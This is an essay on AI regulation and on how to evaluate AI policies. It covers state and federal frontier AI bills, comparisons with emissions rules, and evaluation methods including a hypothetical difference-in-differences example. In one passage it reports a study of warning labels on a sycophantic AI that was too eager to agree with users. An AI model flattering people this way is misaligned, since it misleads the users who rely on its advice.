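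The complaint about conflicting laws is partly justified. A developer operating in several states has to follow different definitions and deadlines, which adds to its legal costs. But where laws differ only in strictness, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. It could meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting every incident within 72 hours. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, which removes duplicate work without stopping states from acting first.

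### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

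Three serious bills were under consideration by December 4. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards | House discussion draft, two Democrats and one Republican |
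| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before release | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Follow a framework, with no binding federal safety standards | House bill led by Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer increases its models' abilities and require human oversight of AI research. The bill's sponsors want it to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would not start for 18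 months. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but incident reporting could begin much sooner.

Developers are lobbying for alternatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Legislators should expect a company to favour rules it can easily meet, even if it supports regulation in general.

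### Rules that force new technology

Most AI laws require companies to document or check what they already do. A government can also set a limit that current products can't meet and give companies a deadline to develop ones that can. Congress did this with car exhaust in 1970. Carmakers protested and won some delays, but most new American cars from the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a device that turns much of the harmful exhaust into less harmful gases. Leaded petrol ruins converters, so the rule also helped bring unleaded petrol to filling stations.

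Several conditions made this easier than it would be for AI. Regulators could measure exhaust with a machine, and every company that sold cars in the country faced the same limit. Engineers had also been working on converters for years, so the law mainly made carmakers adopt and improve an existing idea. An AI rule could work similarly where a good measure exists, such as the share of fraud accusations that turn out to be false. Regulators can't yet set a comparable limit on the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, because no one can measure that risk well enough.

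The EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, leaves more of the choice to companies. Power stations and large factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade these permits. A company that invents a cleaner process can sell the permits it no longer needs. But companies can also cut emissions by switching fuel or producing less, so a fall in emissions doesn't by itself show that the market encouraged invention. AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon, and permits for "risk" would be worth little if nobody could agree how much risk each model created.

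### Small firms, relocation and voluntary promises

Regulation often costs small firms more in proportion to their size. If a company needs $200,000 of legal work and testing to comply, that is 20% of sales for a firm that sells $1 million a year and 0.02% for one that sells $1 billion. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 to one-person app developers as well as to Google, although some of its duties depend on the size of the business or the risk. Such a law can lead small developers to withdraw their apps. The number of apps withdrawn would be a poor measure of the harm, because some have hardly any users and others may depend on practices the law aims to stop. The law may do more harm by keeping new apps from being built, which is harder to observe.

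Frontier laws avoid most of this cost by exempting small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required audits only for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Colorado can't use such a high threshold, because a small landlord's screening software can harm tenants as much as a large landlord's. The state could instead publish standard notices and a free test for small firms.

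Companies are unlikely to relocate because of rules about sales, but they may still avoid a small market or delay a product there. This is a good reason for states and countries to agree on definitions and reporting forms, but a weaker reason to have no rules, particularly in markets as large as the EU and California.

The alternative to binding rules is to rely on companies' promises. Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS cites a tracker of those commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found in a 2025 index that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The grades depend on the graders' standards, but anyone can check whether a company has published its tests.

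The US government has also become less willing to rely on promises. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A statute would make that demand more durable and could give developers a right of appeal. An audit costs the few companies that can afford to train frontier models little compared with what they spend on development, so Congress has good reason to make audits compulsory for them.

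## Measuring whether a tool changed AI development

A company can comply fully with an AI rule without changing how it builds AI. To find out whether a policy worked, an evaluator has to decide what change would count as success, then estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the policy. Research on AI policy rarely includes such an estimate, partly because governments seldom collect the necessary data before a policy starts.

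### Four levels of result

Suppose a state requires companies that sell benefits chatbots to test them in Spanish. The rule could have results at four levels.

| Level | What it would mean here | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork filed | Suppliers submit test reports | Count the reports |
| Conduct changed | Suppliers test each version and fix the errors they find | Compare test records with release dates |
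| Product changed | Chatbots give fewer wrong answers in Spanish | Test them on new questions |
| Harm reduced | Fewer Spanish speakers lose benefits because of bad advice | Check benefit records and appeals |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A supplier might write its report after releasing the chatbot, or run the tests and ignore the errors. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed three studies of impact assessments, in which public bodies consider a system's effects in advance. The assessments improved transparency and privacy during design, but the gains faded later because organisations put documentation ahead of action.

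A better product can also fail to reduce harm. If a chatbot's share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 5%, a city might respond by sending it 30,000 enquiries a month instead of 10,000. The number of wrong answers would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Whether this left residents worse off would depend on how often they got wrong answers from the human advisers they used to call.

Some laws, such as Utah's on mental health chatbots, require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their mind about a policy issue. A prominent notice that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference: their views still shifted by 13.1 points. A notice that also revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions cut the shift to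 6.3 points. Every company could therefore comply with a law requiring the first notice without making its chatbots less persuasive. People may have a right to know they are talking to a machine, but a legislator who wants to limit persuasion would need to require the second notice.

Whether a tool appears to work also depends on what is measured. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that was too eager to agree with its users. Explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them, so measuring trust alone would have made the labels look successful.

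Public records don't always show whether a policy was carried out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though agencies may have carried out others without publishing anything. It also cites a finding that only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit AI safeguards, which leaves evaluators few such conditions to study.

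Companies may also have good reasons not to file. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that disclosing training data may expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims, which could cost more than the penalty for not filing.

### Ways to estimate an effect

| Design | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Asks people what they changed and why | People may credit the policy with changes they would have made anyway |
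| Document count | Counts the reports or contracts that meet a requirement | Doesn't show what caused them |
| Before-and-after comparison | Measures the same thing before and after the policy | Something else may have caused the change |
| Difference-in-differences | Compares the change in a covered group with the change in an uncovered one | The groups might have changed by different amounts anyway |
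| Staggered introduction | Follows groups that come under the policy at different times | The comparison ends once everyone is covered |
| Random assignment | Lets chance decide who gets an audit or a grant | Needs many participants, and results may differ elsewhere |

Interviews are best for learning how a policy works, but are weak evidence of how much effect it had. At Stanford, for example, far more researchers said the ethics review had influenced them than could name a specific change.

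Document counts are popular because they need only public information. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of promises the companies had made since 2023. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple, the last to sign, to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. A high score may also reflect things the company was already doing. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they did differently because of their promises.

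Before-and-after comparisons are especially risky in AI because the technology improves quickly. If a supplier moves its chatbot to a newer model, its Spanish answers will probably get better whether or not there is a rule.

Comparing places with and without a rule avoids some of this problem, but only if the evaluator measures what the rule covers. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used detection software on campaign material from 12,977 candidates for US office. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though they used modestly less in federal races. Most of these laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, but the study measured all the AI text and images it could detect. The laws could therefore have reduced deceptive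 videos without affecting these results.

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much two groups changed, so they don't have to start out the same. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) used it to study LinkedIn's restriction on training AI with data from its members in Hong Kong. Compared with firms in Singapore, those in Hong Kong had better labour-market outcomes after LinkedIn began using the data, worse outcomes after it stopped and better outcomes again after it resumed. An unrelated event might explain one of these changes, but is unlikely to explain all three. The study measured how the restriction affected firms' labour-market outcomes, so on its own it can't show whether the gain in privacy was worth the harm to those outcomes.

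When a tool is introduced at different dates for different groups, evaluators can repeat this kind of comparison at each date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this at a company that had ordered its software developers to double their output. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This estimates the effect of using AI, but not the effect of the company's order. Policy evaluators also need to distinguish the effect of a practice from the effect of requiring it. Testing may greatly improve chatbots, but a law that requires testing will achieve little if most suppliers already test or if the rest ignore it.

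Random assignment is the most convincing design because companies don't choose their own group, which removes the selection problem in studies of certified firms. A city that can afford to audit only 100 of its 400 suppliers could choose 50 because it suspects a problem and 50 at random from the rest. Comparing the randomly chosen 50 with the 300 unaudited suppliers would show what an audit changes. A funder with 60 equally good proposals and money for 30 could draw lots and follow both groups. Some applicants would object to a lottery, but ranking nearly equal proposals also involves a lot of luck.

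There are only about five frontier developers, so none of these statistical designs works well for them. Regulators will have to rely more on inspecting records and investigating incidents.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires some AI suppliers to publish their test results, and an evaluator compares those suppliers with similar ones that the rule doesn't cover.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
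|---|---|---|---|
| Covered suppliers that publish results | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Uncovered suppliers that publish results | 18% | 35% | 17 points |

estimated effect = (50 − 20) − (35 − 18) = 13 points

Uncovered suppliers also published more, perhaps because private customers had begun to ask for results, so attributing the whole 30-point increase to the rule could overstate its effect. If covered suppliers had followed the same trend without the rule, 37% of them would have published anyway.

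The evaluator can't observe what the covered suppliers would have done without the rule, but can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If covered suppliers were already pulling ahead by five points a year, much of the 13 points probably isn't due to the rule.

The margin of error also depends on the number of suppliers. With 100 in each group, and assuming none stopped publishing, it would be about 12 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points.

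Even a precise estimate would show only that the rule led more suppliers to publish test results, not that they improved their products.

### What could distort the estimate

An uncovered supplier may start publishing because its covered competitors do, much as green building spread to Californian cities that had no rule of their own. This spillover makes the comparison group look too much like the covered group, so the estimated effect is too low. The estimate can instead be too high if covered suppliers keep the testing firms so busy that uncovered ones can't get tests.

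Suppliers may also comply early. If the government announces the rule a year ahead, some will start publishing before it comes into force, so the "before" figure will already include part of the rule's effect.

Relabelling usually makes a rule look more effective than it was. For example, a supplier might rename an old marketing sheet "test results" and publish nothing new. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found a similar gap between words and actions in China. Some companies there already talked about AI more than they invested in it. After ChatGPT's release drew attention to AI, they talked about it even more, while their investment fell relative to other firms in their industry.

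The next table corrects the original estimate for each problem, again with illustrative figures.

| Problem | What really happened | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Without the rule, only 30% of uncovered suppliers would have published | (50 − 20) − (30 − 18) = 18 points |
| Early compliance | Only 14% of covered suppliers published before the announcement, against 18% of uncovered ones | (50 − 14) − (35 − 18) = 19 points |
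| Relabelling | Only 40% of covered suppliers published real results | (40 − 20) − (35 − 18) = 3 points |
| All three | All of the above | (40 − 14) − (30 − 18) = 14 points |

With all three problems, the answer is almost back to 13, but only because the errors happen to cancel out. An evaluator can't count on that and should look for each problem separately. Reading a sample of the published results would reveal relabelling, and asking suppliers that weren't covered why they started publishing would give some idea of the spillover.

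When companies hide what they do, researchers can put them or their products in the wrong group. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter requires creators to disclose their use of AI, and *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that projects that disclosed AI use had worse results than similar projects that disclosed none. Creators therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI. If they hide it, their projects are counted in the comparison group, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

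### What to settle before the policy starts

Most of these problems are much easier to prevent than to correct, so the government should arrange four things before it announces the rule on test results.

- Baseline data. It should record how many suppliers publish results, and test a sample of their products, before they hear about the rule. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) warns that regulators often have only voluntary and inconsistent disclosures to work with.
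- A comparison group. This could be suppliers just below the size limit, suppliers in a neighbouring state or those that the rule will cover a year later. The government should follow enough of them to detect the smallest effect it would care about.
- Access to contracts and grant reports. Each contract or grant should let an independent evaluator see test results and progress reports, with protection for trade secrets. The government may have to pay uncovered suppliers to take part, since they have no duty to help.
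- A review date. The government should say when it will judge the rule, which measure it will use and what result would lead it to change course. Otherwise officials can pick whichever measure looks best.

Evaluation also requires records of what happened, which US agencies that bought AI often failed to keep. A small city can't afford a large study of every purchase, but it could pool results with other cities that use the same contract terms. This would also give the evaluator a larger sample.

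### What reviews of AI governance have found

Recent reviews have found little research on effects. Gagua and colleagues searched for work on responsible AI in the public sector and found 1,301 documents, of which 21 were empirical studies that met their criteria. All 21 reported outcomes of some kind, but most were small case studies, and nine came from Scandinavia. The review grouped the outcomes by theme and did not estimate the size of any effect.

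Those studies described 75 measures, such as audits, staff training and ethics boards. The most common intended result was greater transparency (26 cases), and the most common unintended result was a failure of accountability (28 cases). These counts suggest that public bodies find it easier to publish information than to hold anyone accountable for mistakes. They don't mean that the measures usually backfire, because one measure can have several results and researchers may prefer to study troubled projects.

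For *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues screened 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI. They assessed the quality of the frameworks but did not measure whether patients did better under them. Only six frameworks came from original research, and 17 scored three or less out of seven on how practical they would be to carry out. Eighteen included validation or evaluation as a step in AI governance. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a case study of one health institution, describes the link between governance and clinical outcomes as "largely unexamined".

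Evidence is lacking partly because too little time has passed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail how the EU's rules for general-purpose models, South Korea's AI law and California's SB 53 will affect companies' practices or actual risks. But more time won't produce evidence if nobody evaluates the systems already in use. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports almost no evaluation of the 234 public-sector AI systems documented in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its first author leads an association of algorithmic auditors, which would benefit from more audits, but the finding is consistent with the other reviews.

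### How much evidence to wait for

Governments often have to decide on AI rules before such evidence exists, and researchers disagree about how long to wait. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make a major commitment to address it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

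The best argument for a high standard of evidence is that a strict rule does definite harm, while its benefits may never appear. If a state makes every chatbot pass a $500,000 test that turns out not to predict errors, it will have driven out small suppliers and reassured residents for no good reason. The testing firms would then have an interest in keeping the rule.

The best argument against waiting for more evidence is that the available evidence is biased. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A technology can also seem safe until a rare disaster occurs, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful flights. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from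 waiting, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers work. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They recommend 15 process measures, and they judged that by February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine.

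The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 essay also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Both sides would probably accept a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents.

But process rules create work for both companies and regulators. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registering a model but less so for a dozen duties at once. In a workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as high effort and low impact. They may have undervalued records that mainly help outsiders, but staff who see no point in a task are more likely to do it for show. Regulators also have limited time, and *The Limits of AI Data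 Transparency Policy* warns that enforcing disclosure can divert them from tackling worse practices. A process rule should therefore have a review date too, when officials check whether anybody used the information.

The amount of evidence a policy needs should depend on how much harm would result from wrongly adopting it or wrongly rejecting it. A reporting rule that costs little and is easy to repeal needs only a plausible case, while a ban on a useful product needs much stronger evidence, unless the product could cause severe harm that is hard to undo. In that case, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights, officials have to rely on tests, expert judgment and near misses.
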